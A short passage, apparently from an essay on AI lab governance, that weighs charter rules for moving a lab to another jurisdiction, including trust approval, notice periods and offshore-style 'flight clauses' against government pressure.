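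A complete ban on moving would be dangerous for a lab that fears its own government. Founders could instead allow a move only if an independent trust agrees and the new charter preserves the lab's purpose, the trust's powers and someone's right to enforce them. They could also require advance notice, as California's agreement with OpenAI does for some changes, though a long notice period would give a hostile government time to stop the move.

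Some offshore trusts contain "flight clauses", which automatically change the trustee and the governing law if a stated event occurs, such as a revolution or an attempt to seize the assets. A lab could similarly let its trust order a move if a government tried to make the lab abandon its mission. An automatic trigger would be riskier for a lab than for a trust that holds investments. If it was unclear whether the event had occurred, two boards could claim to run the company, while its staff, computers and models remained within the government's reach.
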